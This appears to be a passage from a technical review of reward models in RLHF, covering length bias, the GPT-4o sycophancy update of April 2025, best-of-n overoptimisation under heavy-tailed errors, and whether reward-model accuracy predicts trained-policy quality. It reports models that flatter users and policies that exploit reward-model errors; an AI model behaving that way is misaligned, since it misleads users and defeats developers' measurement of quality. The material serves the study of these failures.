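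Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models favoured structured responses in 89.5 percent of cases, and that their preferences about jargon and vagueness differed from people's more than half the time. New human ratings can catch these errors because raters don't share them. The direction of length bias also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model favours wordier correct answers over shorter correct ones, while some leading models overcorrect and penalise the wordier answers.

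*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a stricter version of Frick and colleagues' check on votes for the shorter answer. It uses only pairs in which the losing response is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much formatting. Such a test can show that a reward model relies too much on length, but it cannot identify the votes in which people chose a longer answer for no good reason.

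### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval misled the company about a model used in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

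Offline evaluations before release were generally positive, and in small A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

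OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early testing phase and improve its existing evaluations. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows that offline tests and user preferences can both favour a model that the developer withdraws within days, but it does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes.

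### Better references than a quick rating

A developer who suspects a shared mistake can look for a reference that is less prone to it. The simplest option is to give raters more time. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people without time limits set the correct answers, so unhurried readers can settle questions that hurried ones get wrong. But the experiment did not vary the time limit, so it cannot show how many errors a few extra minutes would have prevented. Giving raters more time also helps little if the reward model lacks the information it needs. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points after training against it, probably because the reward model never saw the passages.

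In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, expert raters found about five times as many factual errors as crowdworkers in ordinary responses and about eleven times as many in authoritative ones. The experts were the researchers themselves, working carefully, so their advantage may have come from effort as much as knowledge. Experience alone did not prevent mistakes by Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were practised readers and programmers.

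Raters can also have help, such as a model that criticises the answer, writes test cases, breaks the task into parts or debates another model. Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of help but note that most studies of it had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Good results on ordinary mistakes might not carry over to outputs that training has selected for being convincing.

The evidence most directly supports rewarding verified answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for correctness, correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the original rewards. Evaluator approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer who compared the policies by approval alone might have rejected the more accurate one. Verification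 also catches only the errors that the check covers, as the two-test reward for programs shows.

The relevant outcome of advice may come long after the rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring that outcome. In one experiment, 804 people read AI responses to a described conflict; in another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality. Participants who received sycophantic responses were also less willing to repair the conflict than those who received non-sycophantic ones, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second. They stated these intentions straight after the exchange, so the experiments don't show whether fewer of them apologised.

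Cheng and colleagues point out that personal advice lacks a ground truth, and the online verdicts and columnists' answers they used for comparison probably reflect American norms. Apologising might also be the wrong response to some conflicts. For prompts without a ground truth, a developer can report several measures side by side, such as immediate approval, judgments from people outside the dispute and later regret, without treating any of them as the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires a detector that distinguishes warranted agreement from flattery. Training against that detector would favour responses that exploit its mistakes.

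## Errors among the highest-scored outputs and the number of samples

A reward model can pick worse responses as the number of samples grows, even when they are judged against a reliable reference rating, such as a verified answer. Whether this happens depends on the model's errors among the few responses it scores highest, and ordinary agreement statistics give these responses very little weight.

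With 64 samples per prompt, 47 percent of the selected responses come from the top 1 percent of the policy's score distribution, because the chance that none of the 64 falls there is 0.99^64, or 53 percent. Only 2 percent of random pairs include a response from that top 1 percent. A reward model that ordered every one of those pairs wrongly would lose at most two points of pairwise accuracy, which is less than the margin of error in a test with 1,000 pairs.

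### Quality at each score quantile

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the result of best-of-n through a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at position u (from 0 to 1) in the score ranking. With the n × u^(n−1) weighting derived earlier, the average quality of the selected response is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

The effect of one more sample is

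V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at position u. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n responses all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. In that case the selection moves up past u, and quality changes by however much Q rises or falls there. A probability can't be negative, so if Q never falls, V never falls either. Quality can decline with n only if Q turns down somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

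The position of the downturn determines when it becomes visible. Suppose that a response's chance of being correct equals its position in the ranking, except in a small group at the very top, where the chance is only 30 percent. Two invented reward models differ in the size of that group:

| n | Correct, if the top 5% are faulty | Correct, if the top 0.5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 50% |
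| 4 | 67% | 79% |
| 16 | 56% | 89% |
| 64 | 32% | 79% |
| 256 | 30% | 49% |

Someone who tested the second reward model with up to 16 samples would see steady improvement and might reasonably choose to use 256, which would cancel the whole gain. As a rule of thumb, scoring errors among the top 1/k of responses begin to matter when the number of samples approaches k.

### Light and heavy error tails

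In the simplest account of why Q might turn down, each score is true quality plus an error independent of quality. Whether Q turns down then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If a policy's answers are right half the time, with quality 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an answer with score s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is right are p(s − 1) / p(s), where p is the probability density of errors.

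The table gives the resulting chance of a right answer under three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1. Laplace errors have tails that shrink exponentially, and Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom have much heavier tails.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
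| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 6 is so much rarer than an error of 5 that a score of 6 almost certainly belongs to a right answer. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so increases in the score beyond 1 give no more information about whether the answer is right. With Student-t errors, an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19, and a very high score is mostly evidence of a large scoring error.

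Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern for any quality scale with a maximum and a minimum. As n grows, the quality of the selected output approaches the maximum with Gaussian errors, as in the joint normal model, plateaus with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to that of a random pick with heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with Student-t errors, a higher overall correlation between score and quality only made the decline later and smaller. With the heaviest tails they tried, quality peaked at n = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at n = 32 when it was 0.95. By n = 512, quality had fallen from its peak by 0.50 standard deviations in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

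An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), distinguished between light and heavy tails for quality without an upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that very strong selection ends up no better than no selection. One reader objected that this is merely a return to the starting point, and the reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill it had learned.

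*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) developed the essay into a result about the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. For example, suppose the original policy's scores have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t² of exceeding any score t above 1. The average score is then 2. A new policy writes the same responses, except that 1 percent of them score above 1,000, where previously one in a million did. Its average score is about 22, but its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08 nats. If instead one response in 100,000 scores above a million, the average is again about 22 and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. A KL penalty can't prevent this because the change barely increases the penalty, and average quality hardly changes because nearly all the responses are the same as before. The paper proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them.

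Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy writing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

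Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should never make quality fall, yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. They also mention that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Larger errors on worse answers

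Independence is a strong assumption. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls it implausible, since people usually worry about a proxy that works in familiar situations and breaks down in unfamiliar ones. A counterexample in another comment shows how fragile the good result for light tails is. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution and the errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then raises quality without limit. Now remove the error from every response that is more than one standard deviation from average in quality. The reward model has become more accurate, but the selected responses can no longer average more than one standard deviation above the mean. A score of 6 is now far more likely to come from a middling response with a large error than from a response of that true quality. (The comment puts the limit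 at zero, but it should be one, because among the responses that still have errors the better ones need a smaller error to reach the same score.)

If a reward model's errors are largest on the worst responses, selecting the highest-scored response can do worse than picking one at random. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with response quality, selection from a very large number of samples (n) converges on the quality level where the errors have the widest spread. They simulated errors about seven times as large for the worst responses as for the best. In one run, quality peaked at n = 4, and by n = 512 it had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations, to below the average for a random pick. In another, the reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 82.8 percent, yet quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations.

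For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A right answer outscores a wrong one with probability

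Φ((1 − 0) / √(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71 percent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the wrong answers' maximum starts lower but grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives the point where it catches up:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)) = exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.4

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, with c for correct and w for wrong. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n. The table shows the full calculation for a policy that is correct half the time. Its last column swaps the two standard deviations, so the correct answers have the wider spread.

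| n | Selections from the top 1% of scores | Correct, wrong answers more spread out | Correct, right answers more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 5% | 65% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% | 99% |
| 256 | 92% | 35% | over 99% |

Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 71 percent, and with two samples, their highest-scored answers are right equally often. With 256 samples, the highest-scored answer is right nearly every time under one model and about a third of the time under the other. Under the less accurate of the two at 256 samples, the share of right answers peaks at 69 percent, near the 84th percentile of scores. Above that peak, wrong answers outnumber right ones only in the top 0.8 percent of scores.

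Pairwise accuracy alone is not enough to estimate n*, because a small change in spread can greatly change the crossover while changing accuracy only slightly. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1.5, pairwise accuracy would rise only three points, to 74 percent, but n* would be about 270,000.

If wrong answers have the higher mean score but right answers have the wider spread of scores, quality first falls as n grows and later recovers. Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect score does not imply any one shape for the curve of quality against n.

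Yano and colleagues checked the pattern on real scores. They took 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy, in mathematics, formal proof and programming, and scored them with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

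They also propose a way to stop sampling early without labels. After at least 32 samples, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the higher one comes from correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated crossover. For the reward model most prone to decline, the method beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples on the datasets where accuracy declined, but it did not improve accuracy elsewhere. It can stop too soon if the higher distribution comes from wrong answers.

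### An audit of 65 combinations

In an October 2026 audit, Gui and colleagues looked for harmful tails in existing data. They used the correctness half of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 32 responses per prompt, and paired each of its five tasks with each of 13 trained reward models, for 65 combinations. For each combination, they computed the tail excess, the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the four highest-scoring responses are correct less often than the full set.

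Six of the 65 values were negative, and all six came from MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. In the table, the best n and the loss are for the full data:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ordinary rank accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best n | Loss by n = 32, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
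| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, not selecting at all worked best. The highest-scored wrong programs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of the function.

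Gui and colleagues tested whether limiting n helps. They split the prompts in half, and if the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best limit on n from that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. Compared with best-of-32, this cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points (interval 5.2 to 13.8) on the six combinations with negative tails and 0.85 points (0.19 to 1.68) over all 65, since most combinations needed no cap. A softer method, which draws from all 32 responses but favors higher-ranked ones, gained 9.2 and 0.7 points, respectively, so the audit does not show that a hard cap is better.

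Ordinary rank accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the tail excess did. The researchers compared the two measures by AUC, the probability that a measure assigns a higher risk to a case where the cap clearly helped than to one where it did not. The AUC was 0.983 for the tail excess and 0.972 for rank accuracy, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.042. Only nine of the 130 half-samples were clear successes for the cap, so there was little data to separate the two measures. The result is unsurprising because all six reward models in the table were close to chance or worse at ordering right and wrong programs. Checking their accuracy on this task would already have given reason not to use them. None of these 65 combinations resembled the simulated reward model that had 82.8 percent accuracy and a harmful tail.

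The tail excess is useful in practice because it indicates roughly which values of n are at risk and uses the same labelled responses as the accuracy figure. The labels are necessary, however. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing, because the shape of the score distribution alone does not show whether the top-scored answers are right.

A result for one policy may not hold for another. On MBPP+, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the other five negative cases also changed sign between policies. A pool of 32 responses also doesn't support conclusions about larger n. The researchers prove that, for any finite pool, a rare fault among the highest-scored responses could leave the observed curve almost unchanged and still undo the gains at larger n.

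In a separate test with larger pools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and 1,319 easier ones, and four open reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none showed a clear decline in correctness up to n = 256. When Tulu-3 8B received the answer alone, correctness on the harder problems peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6.0 points at n = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). Ordinary accuracy also dropped, from 74 to 58 percent. There was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept, so the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause.

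### Accuracy among good responses

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also puts most weight on the top of the score distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for an ideal policy when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Write q(u) for the true quality of a response with score u, and β for the weight of the penalty. The policy's average quality is then

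∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

With β = 0.1, a response at the top gets 2.7 times the weight of one at the 90th percentile and 148 times the weight of one at the median. The KL divergence depends only on β, so two reward models with different errors can be compared at equal divergence. In these calculations, a reward model that ranks the best 10 percent of responses correctly and misorders all the others comes close to the ideal result at moderate divergence. One that misorders the top 10 percent does well at low divergence but badly as divergence increases. The first result assumes that the misordered responses stay below the top 10 percent, but a real reward model that scores bad responses inaccurately may give some of them top scores, as in the crossover example.

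The experiment used rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria, each written for one prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it by looking for differences between two strong responses. Each pair came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a diverse group of excellent models. GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against the criteria, and the resulting score was the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy.

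The researchers measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, on pairs from the untrained policy and on pairs from a stronger model. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the trained policies with that stronger model:

| Rubric refined with | Accuracy, weaker responses | Accuracy, stronger responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
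| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One better pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four better pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four better, diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

Ties counted as errors, so accuracy of 40 percent is not necessarily worse than guessing. The most direct support for the theory is that using one better pair instead of one good pair gave slightly lower accuracy on weaker responses, higher accuracy on stronger ones, and a better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the rubrics that produced the best policies were slightly less accurate on strong responses than those refined with four better pairs. Each accuracy figure is based on 1,000 prompts, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

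In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, the win rates of policies trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then fell quickly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so these win rates do not measure what people would prefer. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined. The refined rubrics also contained more detailed criteria and were more accurate on weaker responses, so greater accuracy on the strongest responses may not explain the whole improvement.

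## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

A developer who picks a reward model for its benchmark accuracy expects it to lead to better outputs than other reward models would. To test this, researchers use each of several reward models to select responses from the same policy or to train a copy of that policy, then correlate benchmark accuracy with the judged quality of the results. Each reward model provides only one data point and can require a full training run, so most of these studies are small.

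| Source | Reward models | Policy | Method | Judge of the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reinforcement learning | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Training on pairs | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Best-of-1,280 | A gold reward model | 0.75 |
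| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | A gold reward model | 0.64 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Best-of-16 | A model judge | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | A model judge | 0.37 |

The last two figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings rather than scores. The 0.72 can be calculated from the scores Malik and colleagues publish for each of the 17 reward models.

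### Selecting with best-of-n

In the largest study, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They then graded only the responses that each reward model ranked highest. A reward model's average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the best predictor, and the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

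If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.87 would run from 0.82 to 0.91. But Malik and colleagues trained variants of a few base models for the project, so many of the 113 were probably closely related, and the true uncertainty is larger.

The result also depends on using a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger ones, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the reward model's selection to make much difference. With those policies, results on different benchmarks no longer correlated even with one another. A developer with a strong policy can therefore expect smaller differences between reward models, and probably a weaker correlation with accuracy.

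Wen and colleagues studied the same question without human labels. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They measured a version of recovery, defined as the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy divided by the gain from optimising against the gold model. For best-of-n, accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75. The ten models yield 90 combinations of proxy and gold model, but these provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would. The proxies also differed mainly in how much random label noise they had learned from, which is a simpler fault than a shared human mistake or a preference for long answers.

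Wen and colleagues also checked whether the most accurate proxy gave the best result. They averaged the reciprocal of its rank, so a proxy that always came first would get 1 and one that always came second would get 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning, compared with an expected 0.31 for picking one of nine proxies at random. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing but often missed the best proxy.

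### Training the policy

In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. The experiments were small, using one question-answering dataset, three qualities of an answer (relevance, factuality and completeness), and T5 policies with under a billion parameters. They are an early sign that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, but they are too narrow to show that moderate accuracy is generally better.

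Among these studies, only the one by Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, they built a set of training pairs in which the preferred response was the one that model scored highest and the rejected response had a random rank. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without computing rewards during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which.

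| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. The best and worst policies differ by 44 Elo points, which means that people would choose the best over the worst about 56 percent of the time.

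Accuracy on human votes predicted these scores better than any other single type of measure, with a correlation of 0.71 in the table. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their evaluations overall, and up to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

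Much of the 0.71 comes from the two Athene models, which had both the highest accuracy and the best policies. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.28. OffsetBias-8B agreed with slightly fewer votes than the dummy model that always prefers the longer answer, but its policy came fourth. (Four of the paper's nine authors had also worked on Athene, though the voting was blind.)

The experiments with reinforcement learning all used PPO, a standard algorithm for it. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Three of these were deliberately bad, because the researchers had reversed preferences in their training data. Another five did not match the policy or its training: three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two had learned from a different collection of prompts. The individual scores allow a direct comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement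 learning with the same reward models:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with reinforcement-learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Without the bad and mismatched ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The positive correlation for reinforcement learning depends entirely on the three bad reward models. Without them, the correlation becomes strongly negative, because the mismatched models had some of the highest benchmark scores but produced worse policies than the matched ones.

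One pair of reward models shows the effect of the starting model most clearly. Both were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68 on RewardBench 2, and training against it raised the policy's average benchmark result from 54.1 to 60.4. The one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 73, but training against it raised the result to only 54.5. The Instruct-based model did better for best-of-16, with 56.4 against 53.8. Both starting models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same shortfall.

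Among the nine matched models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the trained policies' results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, so there was little variation for accuracy to predict. Accuracy on the votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations was no more useful here, with a correlation of 0.12 with the results. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. This shows what a developer could achieve by testing checkpoints during training, but it can hide differences in how far the policies declined afterwards.

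### What nine reward models can establish

The sampling distribution of a high correlation is lopsided, so the usual way to get a confidence interval is to transform the correlation, add and subtract the margin of error, and transform back. For Frick and colleagues' highest figure, r = 0.80 with nine reward models, the steps are

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ log(1.80 / 0.20) = 1.099

standard error = 1 / √(9 − 3) = 0.408

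interval for z = 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.408 = 0.298 to 1.899

Converting the ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.96. Accuracy might therefore explain between 8 and 91 percent of the variance in the policies' scores. To raise the lower end to 0.70 with the same observed correlation, the researchers would need about 75 reward models, each with its own trained policy. More votes would help little, because each policy's score already had a margin of about ten points.

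The interval is also valid only if the researchers chose this measure in advance. Frick and colleagues compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, along with several ways of combining them, and 0.80 was the highest correlation they found. With nine reward models, about one in 20 measures unrelated to the outcome would have a correlation above 0.58 by chance. The highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate, as does the highest of many reward-model scores, so a new set of reward models would probably give a lower figure.

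A comparison of only six reward models provides even weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues used six to select responses and to train models, then had Qwen2.5-32B judge how well the responses met each user's personal criteria. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark strongly predicts these results. Their benchmark did rank the reward models better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six items reaches a rank correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy has a margin of only about three percentage points, but reliable accuracies don't make up for having only six reward models.

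Training adds noise that these intervals do not fully reflect. Wen and colleagues report results for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty in two places, and the rank correlation is 0.61 in one and 0.48 in the other, even though the reward models are the same. Training noise alone could therefore account for differences of 0.1 between studies.

### Why the correlations differ

The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model depends most on how widely the reward models vary in accuracy. It shrinks when their accuracies are similar, for the same reason that correlations shrink among the winners of best-of-n. Under the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.51 if a new set of reward models has a third of the original spread in accuracy and everything else stays the same. The nine models in Frick and colleagues' experiment were all popular,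 recent and high-performing on RewardBench. This selection narrowed the range of RewardBench scores in particular, which put RewardBench at a disadvantage in the comparison. Range restriction alone would push the correlation towards zero, and with nine models, chance could easily make it negative.

Wen and colleagues similarly found that accuracy correlated more strongly with best-of-n results among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data than among models trained on different portions of the data. They suggest that the correlation was weaker in the second group because its models' accuracies were too similar.

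Best-of-n is also more predictable than training because it only ranks a fixed set of responses, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, so the result also depends on the algorithm, its settings and how well the reward model suits the policy. Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment falls between the two, because it changes the policy but uses only responses written before training. They warn that their results may not carry over to PPO, where overoptimization may be a bigger problem.

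The correlation also depends on the standard used to judge answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model labelled the accuracy test and judged the result, so both used the same standard. Frick and colleagues came close to this with human voters, because the test votes, the final votes and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. If those voters favoured long answers, a reward model that also gave them higher scores would be more accurate, and its policy would do better in the final votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for length and formatting, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on verified answers stayed the same. Malik and colleagues mostly measured whether answers were correct, so a reward model that helps a policy please voters would not necessarily do well in their study.

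### Which test pairs predict best

Since accuracy depends on the test pairs, some pairs should predict the outcome better than others. Wen and colleagues found that, for best-of-n, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs came from the same kind of task. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of pairs. In reinforcement learning, this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics pairs was just 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training.

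How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the quality of the test responses. For best-of-n, it predicted results best when the preferred response was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor. For reinforcement learning, it did so when the preferred response was of top quality and the rejected one was middling. This fits the argument that accuracy among good responses matters more as optimisation becomes stronger.

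Testing reward models on responses from the policy itself brought no consistent benefit. Compared with the original RewardBench pairs, it lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. This is surprising because accuracy can vary a lot with the source of the responses. But these reward models differed because of random label noise, which probably affects accuracy on most kinds of text. A reward model with a specific weakness, such as overrating one policy's style, could give a different result.

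Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03. Calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's ability to rank whole language models did not predict the quality of the trained policy either. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual votes, and the policy trained on its choices did no better than the untrained one. Building training pairs requires choosing between responses to the same prompt, where errors do not cancel out as they do when scores are averaged for each model.

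### Ruling out bad reward models

These results support using accuracy to reject very bad reward models more than using it to rank good ones. The three reward models with reversed training preferences scored 41, 22 and 6 on RewardBench 2. Policies trained against them averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 on benchmarks, compared with about 60 for policies trained against each matched model that scored 50 or more. Among the nine matched models, however, the one with the highest score produced a slightly worse policy than the one with the lowest.

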